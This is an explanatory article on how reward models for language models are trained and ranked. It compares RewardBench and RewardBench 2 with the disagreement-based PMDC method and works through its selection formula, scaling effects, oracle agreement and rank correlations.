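# How reward model rankings change under different evaluation protocols

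## What does a reward model do, and how does a standard benchmark rank one?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people (or whoever labelled its training data) would prefer. Developers of language models use this number to steer training towards high-scoring answers and, after training, to pick the best of several answers. Many reward models are free to download, and they often disagree. A team that needs one can consult a leaderboard, which usually ranks reward models by accuracy, meaning how often each one gives its highest score to the answer that the test's makers labelled as better. Researchers have since tested reward models in other ways and found that the order changes.

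### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. The label may come from a human annotator, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic check against a known solution. To build the reward model, a developer typically takes an existing language model and replaces the layers that produce the next word with a layer that produces one number.

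The pairs contain no target numbers, only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor, fills the gap. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing through by the first term gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))), so only the difference between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that the labeller prefers A, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of three means 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the preference pairs:

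loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

Here "chosen" is the answer labelled better and "rejected" is the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label. If the two answers score equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen answer scores three points higher and rises to 3.05 if it scores three points lower. A confident mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss, while widening an already large lead barely reduces it.

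The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score's absolute level has no meaning on its own. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the loss. This also means that two reward models' raw scores can't show which model is stricter. Comparisons between models have to use each model's ranking of the answers or rescaled scores.

### The two uses

The better-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here any training of a language model on a reward model's preferences. The language model in training is the policy. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference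 pairs themselves, so that the policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the starting model, act as an implicit reward. A DPO-trained chat model can therefore enter a reward model ranking too: for each answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities and compares the results. (The full formula has a further term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels.)

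Best-of-N does not train the language model. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. How far that score exceeds the others makes no difference. PPO uses the scores themselves to train the language model, so the size of the gaps between them can matter.

### What pairwise accuracy counts

The simplest test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy on preference pairs it did not see in training, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the answer labelled better a higher score than the other answer. The table below shows this for two invented reward models, A and B, on four pairs. Each cell gives the score of the better answer, followed by the score of the worse one.

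| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 and 1.1: right | 3.0 and −1.0: right |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.7: right | 0.9 and 1.0: wrong |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.3: right | 1.9 and 0.2: right |
| 4 | −2.0 and 2.0: wrong | 2.5 and −0.5: right |

Both models get three of the four pairs right, so each has an accuracy of 75% and a leaderboard would show a tie. But accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A barely separates the answers on the pairs it gets right and is wrong by a wide margin on pair 4, while B mostly wins by wide margins and loses pair 2 by a tenth of a point. The Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on these margins, averages 1.49 for A and 0.24 for B.

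The tie also depends on which pairs are in the test. Without pair 4, A scores 100% and B 67%, and removing pair 2 instead reverses those scores. Pairs 1 and 3 don't affect the order, since both models get them right. When two reward models are compared by accuracy, only the pairs on which they disagree affect which one ranks higher. A test with thousands of pairs may have few that separate two strong models, and those few are there because of choices the test's makers made for other reasons.

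### RewardBench

In early 2024 there was no common test of this kind. Developers mostly checked a reward model on held-out pairs from earlier RLHF projects, where accuracy reaches at most 60 to 70% because the human annotators disagree among themselves. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench as a replacement in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. RewardBench is a static benchmark, which means that every reward model is scored separately on the same fixed, published set of prompts and labelled answers. The researchers looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in one of two programs or a factual error in one of two replies.

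The benchmark's core was 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and near-miss answers), Safety, and Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics. The older preference sets formed a fifth section, which was given half weight partly because they were noisy. Random guessing scores 50%. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models. The best, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat but only 76.8 on Chat Hard.

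The top RewardBench scores left little room for improvement. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had a score of 95.0 by the end of 2024. It also reports that the makers of the Skywork reward models had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a database of benchmark results, now lists the test as saturated.

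### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark as *RewardBench 2*, in which about 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that real users typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the evaluations that developers run on finished language models, which makes it harder to tell whether a high reward model score predicts a high score on those evaluations. The team checked the new prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations, and cut an initial pool of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The answers come from 20 language models of varying quality, plus some that people wrote. Malik and colleagues used varied sources because they found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so taking every answer from one model would have given an advantage to reward models built on that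 model.

The format changed as well. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer above all three. Random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between guessing and a good model's score. The same model would also tend to score lower in this format. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three 73% of the time if its errors were independent, and somewhat more often if they cluster on the same prompts.

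| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the makers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Small programs tested the constraint |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a person read every item |
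| Safety | 450 | They comply where a written rubric calls for a refusal | A language model applied the rubric, then a person read every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | By construction; people checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, beside several correct ones | By hand |

The items show what "better" means in each domain. In one Focus item, a user wants the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the three wrong answers are competent essays on its diplomatic effects, its environmental effects and American public opinion. In a Safety item, a user wants a guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The right answer is a refusal, and the other three give instructions. Someone who thinks the guide is harmless would disagree with that label. Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request where they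 expected such disputes, but an accuracy score is always calculated as if the labels were correct.

Scores also depend on how the makers obtained the wrong answers. For Factuality, they used some answers with ordinary mistakes and others from a language model told to insert subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. Using only those would have lowered scores, but it would also have made the domain smaller, so the makers included both kinds.

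Ties needs separate scoring because its prompts have more than one right answer, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow". The domain's score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be wider than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 1.0. It meets both conditions, because "green" is 3.6 above "brown" and only 0.4 below "red". If it instead gives "red" 9.0, "green" 4.0 and "brown" 3.5, it fails the second condition, because "green" is only 0.5 above "brown" but 5.0 below "red". A policy trained on such scores would learn to say "red" more than it would learn to answer correctly. Ties is the only domain in RewardBench 2 where the size of the gaps affects the score.

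The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, one Ties prompt affects the final score nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### Who leads

When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, reward models scored on average about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM, for example, scores 95.0 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Reward models did worst on precise instruction following, where INF-ORM scores 41.9. Scores have risen since, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B now leads Malik and colleagues' published table with 84.1. It is a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, yet it outscores much larger systems, including general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

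Some papers report higher totals for their own systems. The highest in the table below is 85.7, from *Open Rubric System* (2026), which presents OpenRS, a method in which a language model compares answers against written criteria. OpenRS reaches 85.6 with a different underlying model.

| | Average | Focus | Factuality | Safety | Math | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
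| OpenRS (gpt-oss-120b) | 85.7 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

OpenRS's lead over Skywork depends on the averaging rule. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork would lead by 88.7 to 87.1, because it scores much higher on the large Focus domain. Skywork would also lead, by 84.7 to 82.9, if Ties were left out. Ties is the domain where figures from different papers are hardest to compare. *VERA* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, scored Ties by having the judge select an answer, and warns that an average computed that way is not comparable with the published ones.

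Scores also vary by chance. With 160 prompts for precise instruction following and 102 for Ties, the standard error of an average like Skywork's is roughly one point, treating each prompt as an independent trial. Repeated evaluations of the same model also differ slightly. Malik and colleagues report 78.4 for the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, while *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 78.2. A difference of a point or two between neighbours on this leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but the eight-point gap between Skywork and INF-ORM is much larger than this noise.

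The order within a single domain can be quite different from the order by average score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that its own criteria-based judge scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, against 64.1 for a Skywork reward model, but 72.4 on Safety, against 96.7 for the Skywork model. A team that mainly cares about one of these skills would do better to compare scores for that skill than averages.

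Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated. Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling and PPO training, and found mixed results.

RewardBench 2 fixes which answers a reward model compares and who decides which answer is better, and it counts picking the right answer as success. Each of these choices could be different. A tester can compare two reward models only on contested pairs, where their preferences differ most, and have a judge decide which answer in each pair is better. The labels can come from the votes of ordinary users who compared two answers without knowing which language model wrote them. A tester can also train a policy on each reward model and rank the reward models by how good the resulting policies are.

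## How does a disagreement-based test choose its cases and produce a ranking?

A disagreement-based test starts with a large pool of unlabelled answers. Two reward models score the answers, and the tester selects the pairs on which their preferences differ most. An oracle, which may be a language model or a group of people, then judges only those pairs. The main advantage is lower cost, since the tester doesn't pay for verdicts on pairs where the models agree, and those verdicts wouldn't help rank the two models.

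The method comes from vision research. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared formulas that predict how good a picture looks to people. Because an experiment can test only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, they had a computer construct the ones on which two formulas disagree most. Starting from a noisy photograph, the program made one picture that maximized the first formula's score and another that minimized it, while holding the second formula's score constant. If viewers could easily tell which of the two pictures looked better, the result counted against the second formula, which had scored them equally. Five viewers compared 200 such pairs, and a measure of structural similarity beat the older mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels.

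Pictures constructed in this way can look unnatural, and later versions of the test search an existing pool instead. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020) ranked 16 image quality models this way, and *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) ranked 11 image classifiers. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. For each pair among eight chatbots, the study searched for ten varied instructions on which the two models' answers differed most in meaning, and 13 postgraduates chose the better answer or declared a tie. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version for reward models, the Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition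 (PMDC).

### From 10,000 answer pairs to one ranking

PMDC takes its prompts from six public test sets for language models, which cover school mathematics, programming, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and everyday requests. Some reward models may have been trained on these prompts, so Luo and colleagues rewrite them to be more varied and more difficult. They then draw 1,000 of the rewritten prompts at random and collect five answers to each from language models chosen at random from a pool of 20. The five answers to each prompt form ten possible pairs, giving 5,000 answers and 10,000 pairs in total, all unlabeled.

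Ten reward models score all 5,000 answers. Their raw scores are on different scales, so the next step rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

s′(x, y) = (s(x, y) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores that this reward model gives anywhere in the pool. The rescaling never changes which of two answers a model scores higher.

For two reward models A and B, and two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

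D = | [s′_A(y₁) − s′_A(y₂)] − [s′_B(y₁) − s′_B(y₂)] |

Each square bracket is one model's gap between the answers, positive if the model prefers y₁ and negative if it prefers y₂. D can be anything from 0 to 2, and it is largest when the two models strongly favour opposite answers. The ten pairs with the highest D make up the match between A and B. Ten reward models play 45 matches, which gives 450 selected pairs in total. (The published pseudocode places this selection inside the loop over prompts, but the total of 450 only works if each match has a single selection from the whole pool.)

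D can be large even when both models favour the same answer. If A favours y₁ by 0.80 and B favours it by 0.05, D is 0.75, which can be enough to put the pair among the top ten.

The oracle is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its prompt contains the question, the two answers and a list of seven qualities to weigh: accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality. The oracle must return "1" or "2" and cannot declare a tie. Reward model A wins the pair if it prefers the oracle's choice and B does not, and B wins in the opposite case. If both or neither prefer the oracle's choice, the pair counts for neither model.

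Such wasted pairs were probably rare. If exactly one of the two models matched the oracle on every selected pair, the ten models' agreement rates with the oracle would average 50%, and the published rates average 49.9%. (The same average could arise if pairs on which both models were right happened to balance pairs on which both were wrong.)

The wins go into a ten-by-ten table, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the table into one score per reward model. Developers use the same kind of model to train reward models, with answers as the competitors instead of reward models. A fitting program searches for the ten scores that make the recorded wins most probable, with one score fixed at zero as a reference point. It also applies a tiny penalty to large scores, because otherwise the score of a model that won every contest would grow without limit. A reward model that scores 1 point higher than another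 is expected to win 73% of their decided pairs.

If every match had the same number of decided pairs, the Bradley–Terry ranking would be the same as a ranking by total wins. The fit also estimates the distance between neighbours in the ranking and corrects for matches with fewer decided pairs.

### A worked example

One published pair consists of two answers to the question "What will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff?" Both correctly explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, but one gives more detail. The pair is used to compare ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which scored highest in Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench evaluation, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 table.

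| | Shorter answer | More detailed answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.907 | 0.319 | +0.588 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.596 | 0.745 | −0.149 |

The discrepancy is 0.588 − (−0.149) = 0.737. The oracle preferred the more detailed answer, so ArmoRM gets one win against Skywork.

Four-fifths of this discrepancy comes from Skywork's gap. ArmoRM only mildly preferred the detailed answer, but it would have won the point even with a preference of 0.001. The size of the gaps determines whether a pair enters the test, but after that only the direction of each preference counts. In another published pair, about the light that hot metals give off, ArmoRM favours one answer by 0.673 and the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B favours the other by 0.097, giving a discrepancy of 0.770. ArmoRM wins this point too, but here its own strong preference accounts for most of the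 discrepancy.

### What happens when only disagreements count

Suppose two reward models, A and B, score a large set of labelled pairs. Both are right on 70% of the pairs, A alone is right on 15%, B alone on 10%, and neither on 5%. Their accuracies are then 85% and 80%. They pick the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so they disagree on the remaining 25% of pairs. A is right on 15 out of every 25 of these, or 60%, and B on the other 40%, so A's lead grows from five percentage points to twenty.

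In general, A's share of the contested pairs is

½ + (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / (2 × share of pairs that are contested)

If one model leads another by five points in accuracy, it will be right on 75% of the pairs they disagree on if those make up 10% of the test, and on 55% if they make up half. A lopsided result on contested pairs can therefore mean that one model is much better, or that the two are nearly identical and one has a slight edge.

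The calculation also discards the pairs on which the models agree, so it doesn't measure how good either model is. If two reward models are both right on 25% of pairs and both wrong on 50%, and again the first alone is right on 15% and the second alone on 10%, their accuracies are 40% and 35%. Both are worse than guessing, but the models still split their contested pairs 60 to 40. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own competition has this limit, since it compares models with each other and gives no absolute measure of performance. They add that it assumes the competitors are reasonably good.

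They also found that only 53.5% of the images selected because two classifiers disagreed had one classifier right and the other wrong. In 32.9% both were right, typically because the picture contained two objects and each classifier had named one of them. In the remaining 13.6% both were wrong. The corresponding case for reward models is a pair of equally good or equally bad answers. Feng and colleagues' human judges could call such a pair a tie. PMDC's oracle has to pick one answer, which hides the tie and gives one of two opposed reward models a loss for a reasonable preference.

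### Why extreme disagreements can reverse the order

Testing only on contested pairs exaggerates the more accurate model's lead but cannot reverse it, as long as the test uses all the contested pairs or a large enough random sample of them. PMDC instead uses the ten most extreme disagreements, which may not resemble the rest.

Take the same A and B, and a pool of 10,000 pairs. They disagree on 2,500, and A is right on 1,500 of those. Now suppose that A's mistakes are fewer than B's but that A makes them with very large score gaps, perhaps because it gives very high scores to one odd type of answer. The contested pairs might then break down like this:

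| Contested pairs | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 most extreme | 20 | 80 |
| The other 2,400 | 1,480 | 920 |
| All 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

If the top ten resemble the other extreme pairs, B wins the match by about 8 to 2, although A is five percentage points more accurate. These numbers are invented, but Ma and colleagues describe the same situation in the image-quality competition, where a model can be accurate on most samples and still lose to its rivals on a small percentage of corner cases.

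Their version reports two scores for each model to show this. Aggressiveness measures how well a model finds cases that prove others wrong, and resistance measures how well it withstands the cases that others find. A model that is usually right but has a few bad blind spots would have high aggressiveness and low resistance. PMDC combines everything into a single count of wins, so a low position could mean frequent mistakes or just a few severe ones. Someone who worries most about rare, severe errors may want a test that penalizes them, but such a test doesn't measure how often a reward model is right.

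PMDC also has no safeguard against picking ten versions of the same disagreement, so if a reward model has one peculiar habit, pairs that show it could fill most of a match. To limit such repetition, Wang and colleagues kept at most three images for which a classifier predicted the same label. Feng and colleagues added a term to their selection formula that penalises an instruction for resembling those already chosen. Without it, four of their ten writing instructions were about poetry.

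### How one unusual score changes the selection

A single outlying score can change which disagreements count as extreme, because the rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 depends only on the lowest and highest of the 5,000 scores. Suppose a reward model's raw scores run from −10 to 10, so a raw gap of 8 between two answers becomes 8/20, or 0.40. If the other model in the match scores the opposite answer higher by 0.30 after rescaling, D is 0.70. If one unrelated answer in the pool then gets a raw score of 90 from the first model, the range grows from 20 to 100, the gap of 8 shrinks to 0.08, and D falls to 0.38. The pair may drop out of the top ten even though neither model's raw scores for it have changed.

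All the other gaps of this reward model shrink by the same factor, so the pairs selected for its matches will mostly be ones where the opponent has a large gap. This helps the opponent if its strong preferences are usually right and hurts it if they are usually wrong.

The exception is the answer that scored 90. After rescaling, it scores 1.0 and the other four answers to the same prompt score at most 0.2, which gives four pairs with a gap of at least 0.8. The discrepancies in the five published cases lie between 0.60 and 0.83, so these four pairs would have a good chance of being selected unless the opponent scored the same answer nearly as high. This could happen against all nine opponents, in which case 36 of the 90 verdicts on this reward model would concern one answer out of 5,000.

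Differences between prompts can have a similar effect. The Bradley–Terry loss does not penalize a reward model for scoring all the answers to one prompt high and all the answers to another low. PMDC compares answers only within a prompt, so these levels cancel out of the gaps, but they still affect min and max, which may come from two different prompts. A reward model whose general level varies a lot from prompt to prompt will therefore have smaller rescaled gaps than one whose level is steady, even if both separate good answers from bad ones equally well.

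A tester could avoid most of this by replacing each score with its rank among the 5,000, so that one enormous score would sit only one place above the next highest. But ranks would exaggerate small differences wherever many scores lie close together. Luo and colleagues checked how their ranking responds to the number of selected pairs, the random sampling and the choice of judge, but they did not vary the scaling rule in these checks.

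### What it costs

PMDC needs 450 verdicts, 95.5% fewer than the 10,000 it would take to judge every pair in the pool. The number of verdicts doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so adding prompts and answers only requires more scoring. This matters most when people do the judging. Feng and colleagues needed only 280 human comparisons per skill, even with a pool of 30,000 instructions for each.

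The test saves less work as more reward models take part, because the number of matches grows with the square of the number of competitors. Twenty reward models would need 1,900 selected pairs, and 46 would need 10,350, more than the whole pool contains. The number of verdicts needed would be lower, since a verdict on two answers doesn't depend on which reward models are competing and can be reused when the same pair comes up in another match. Adding an eleventh reward model to an existing competition of ten would take ten matches and at most 100 new verdicts.

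The makers of a static benchmark, by contrast, pay for all the labels at the start, and anyone can then test another reward model without buying new ones.

### How stable is the ranking?

Luo and colleagues repeated the ranking with between 2 and 100 selected pairs per match and compared each result with the ranking from 100, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. With only five pairs per match, the order was already very close to the order from 100. Rankings in earlier competitions also stabilized before all the selected cases were used. Feng and colleagues compared their results with the ranking from ten instructions per match and found correlations above 0.95 once they used more than five. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with the ranking from 30 images per match and needed more than 15 to stay above 0.90.

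This check tests less than the range from 2 to 100 suggests, because the 100 most extreme pairs are only 1% of the pool and include every smaller selection. If extreme disagreements favour one reward model and ordinary ones favour another, as in the invented example above, the ranking could be the same at 5 and 100 pairs but reverse at 1,000.

The researchers ran the whole procedure five times with different random prompts and answering models to see how much the ranking depends on chance. Most reward models kept the same position or moved by one. This stability also makes it unlikely that accidental outliers determine the ranking, since each run draws new answers. But a reward model that regularly produces a few enormous scores would be affected in every run.

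When Luo and colleagues replaced the extreme pairs with ten random pairs per match, the rankings varied much more from run to run, partly because random pairs include fewer disagreements. In the 85 and 80% example, the models would disagree on only two or three of the ten pairs, and the rest would not help rank them. A stricter comparison would draw ten pairs at random from those on which the models disagree. This would separate the uncontroversial benefit of skipping agreements from the effect of choosing the most extreme disagreements.

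A single match of ten contested pairs is weak evidence about how two reward models compare. If A is right on 60% of contested pairs and the match uses ten drawn at random, A wins the match about 63% of the time, ties 20% and loses 17%. The overall ranking is more reliable because it pools nine matches for each model. Even with 90 verdicts per model, though, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

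Luo and colleagues also checked the judge on 200 selected pairs. Two other language models and three language processing researchers judged the same pairs, and the researchers' majority vote served as a human oracle.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4-Plus | Majority of three researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | | | 93.0% |

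Claude's verdict differed from the researchers' majority on 11 of the 200 pairs. That is very high agreement for preference judgments, and annotators of the older preference sets that RewardBench was meant to replace disagreed far more often. It seems that on most of PMDC's extreme pairs, one answer looks clearly better to different kinds of judges, while one of the two reward models scores the other answer much higher or at least scores the two about the same. Replacing Claude with one of the other judges would probably change the ranking little.

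### Stability is not validity

All of these checks test whether PMDC gives the same ranking when some detail changes. They don't show that the ranking puts the better reward models on top. An oracle that always preferred the longer answer would rank reward models by how strongly they favor length, and that ranking could be just as stable across different seeds and numbers of pairs. The human majority makes such a crude bias in Claude less likely, provided that the three researchers don't share it. But the researchers judged only pairs that the formula had already selected, so their agreement cannot show that those pairs resemble the ones a reward model will score in use.

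In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues took a reward model built on the ArmoRM design and trained it further on 4,500 selected pairs, using the oracle's verdicts as labels. They report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the six domain scores they print for the retrained model average 58.0, which would make the gain 1.2 points instead of 3.1. Math and Ties improved, while Focus fell by more than five points. This is modest evidence that the verdicts carry some information about answer quality as RewardBench 2 defines it. The experiment doesn't test the ranking of the ten models.

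Researchers checked earlier competitions against established outside measures and used the agreement to argue that a small number of contested cases is enough. Feng and colleagues compared their ranking for mathematical reasoning with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions from which they had also developed their instructions. The two rankings of seven language models differed only in the bottom two places, held by models that each solved fewer than 14% of the problems. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between their competition's ranking and accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers.

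PMDC's ranking differs greatly from RewardBench 2's, and Luo and colleagues cite this as support for their method. They write that the divergence "validates PMDC's core methodological premise", which is that static benchmarks miss failures on unfamiliar cases. *Image Quality Assessment* (2022) uses similar reasoning when it treats a model as overfitted if it does well on standard datasets and badly in a maximum differentiation competition. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would a biased oracle, an unrepresentative set of extreme cases or a scaling rule that favours some reward models over others. A difference between two rankings does not show which of them is wrong. Wang and Simoncelli claimed less for the original method. They thought it could expose a bad model but never prove a good one correct, and they recommended using it alongside conventional testing.

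## How far does the disagreement ranking depart from RewardBench 2, and how is the gap measured?

PMDC ranks ten reward models and puts Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B last, although that model leads the published RewardBench 2 table. Luo and colleagues plot the two rankings side by side and describe "substantial rank reshuffling", but they do not calculate how strongly the rankings agree. The agreement can be calculated from the published scores, but it depends heavily on which models are included.

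### The two rankings side by side

The Bradley–Terry scores in the table use ArmoRM as the zero point. The agreement rate is the share of a model's selected pairs on which it prefers the same answer as the oracle. The last column ranks the nine models with a known RewardBench 2 score.

| PMDC rank | Reward model | Bradley–Terry score | Agreement with oracle | RewardBench 2 score | RewardBench 2 rank |
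|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 | 4 |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 76.7 | 3 |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3% | – | – |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 | 6 |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.000 | 48.3% | 66.5 | 8 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 | 7 |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.2 | 2 |
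| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7% | 32.0 | 9 |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 74.7 | 5 |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 | 1 |

Malik and colleagues give the RewardBench 2 scores of QRM, URM, ArmoRM and the two original Skywork models in their paper, and the 84.1 in their later table. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report the scores of the other two V2 models, which they built themselves. The DeBERTa model's 32.0 is second-hand. It comes from the model card of a different reward model, EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, which quotes the official leaderboard. The Mistral model has no score in either paper's main table. Its model card appears to be *reward model Mistral 7B instruct Unified Feedback*, which reports 77.4% accuracy on test pairs from the same collection as the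 training data, so the figure isn't comparable with a RewardBench 2 score.

Model versions are a possible source of error. Luo and colleagues don't give version numbers for the two original Skywork models. Both also have a "v0.2", which Malik and colleagues score separately, at 75.3 instead of 75.8 and 71.7 instead of 73.1. Using the v0.2 scores would not change any position in the last column, and neither would using 78.4 instead of 78.2 for the V2-Qwen3 model.

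Luo and colleagues also describe the last four models in their list as "recent Skywork-V2 series models". One of the four is the DeBERTa model, a 435-million-parameter model that a different developer, OpenAssistant, released in 2023. Only three of the ten models belong to the V2 series, and they take places 7, 9 and 10.

### Three measures of agreement

Three measures are common for comparing two sets of scores. Each ranges from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete agreement).

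Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of models. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders,

tau = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. If a model has the score x on one test and y on the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models,

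r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho is what one gets by putting ranks instead of scores into Pearson's formula.

Five of PMDC's ten models also have a score in Malik and colleagues' paper. Ranking only these five against each other gives the following.

| | PMDC rank | RewardBench 2 rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
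| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The two tests rank the five models in much the same order, with only the top two and the bottom two swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the ten pairs of models, eight keep their order and two reverse, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Pearson's r between the Bradley–Terry scores and the RewardBench 2 scores is 0.60. But with only five models, two unrelated rankings would reach a rho of at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen, because eight of the 120 possible orders agree with RewardBench 2 at least this well.

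Each of the three measures can mislead. Because rho squares the rank differences, one model that moves a long way can outweigh several that move a little. Tau counts every reversed pair equally, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs keep their order. But tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same two rankings, as it is here, so a tau from one paper should not be compared with a rho from another. Both measures also ignore the size of the gaps between models' scores, so a swap between two neighbours in the ranking counts the same whether they are nearly tied or far apart.

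Pearson's r takes the gaps between scores into account, but it measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, so its value depends on the scale. Replacing the Bradley–Terry scores with agreement rates raises r from 0.60 to 0.63, even though the order of the models stays the same. A single extreme score can also dominate r, as with the DeBERTa model discussed below.

### One family accounts for most of the reordering

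Adding the three Skywork V2 models turns the positive correlation into a slightly negative one.

| Models included | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same five and three Skywork V2 models | −0.29 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| The same eight and the DeBERTa model | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

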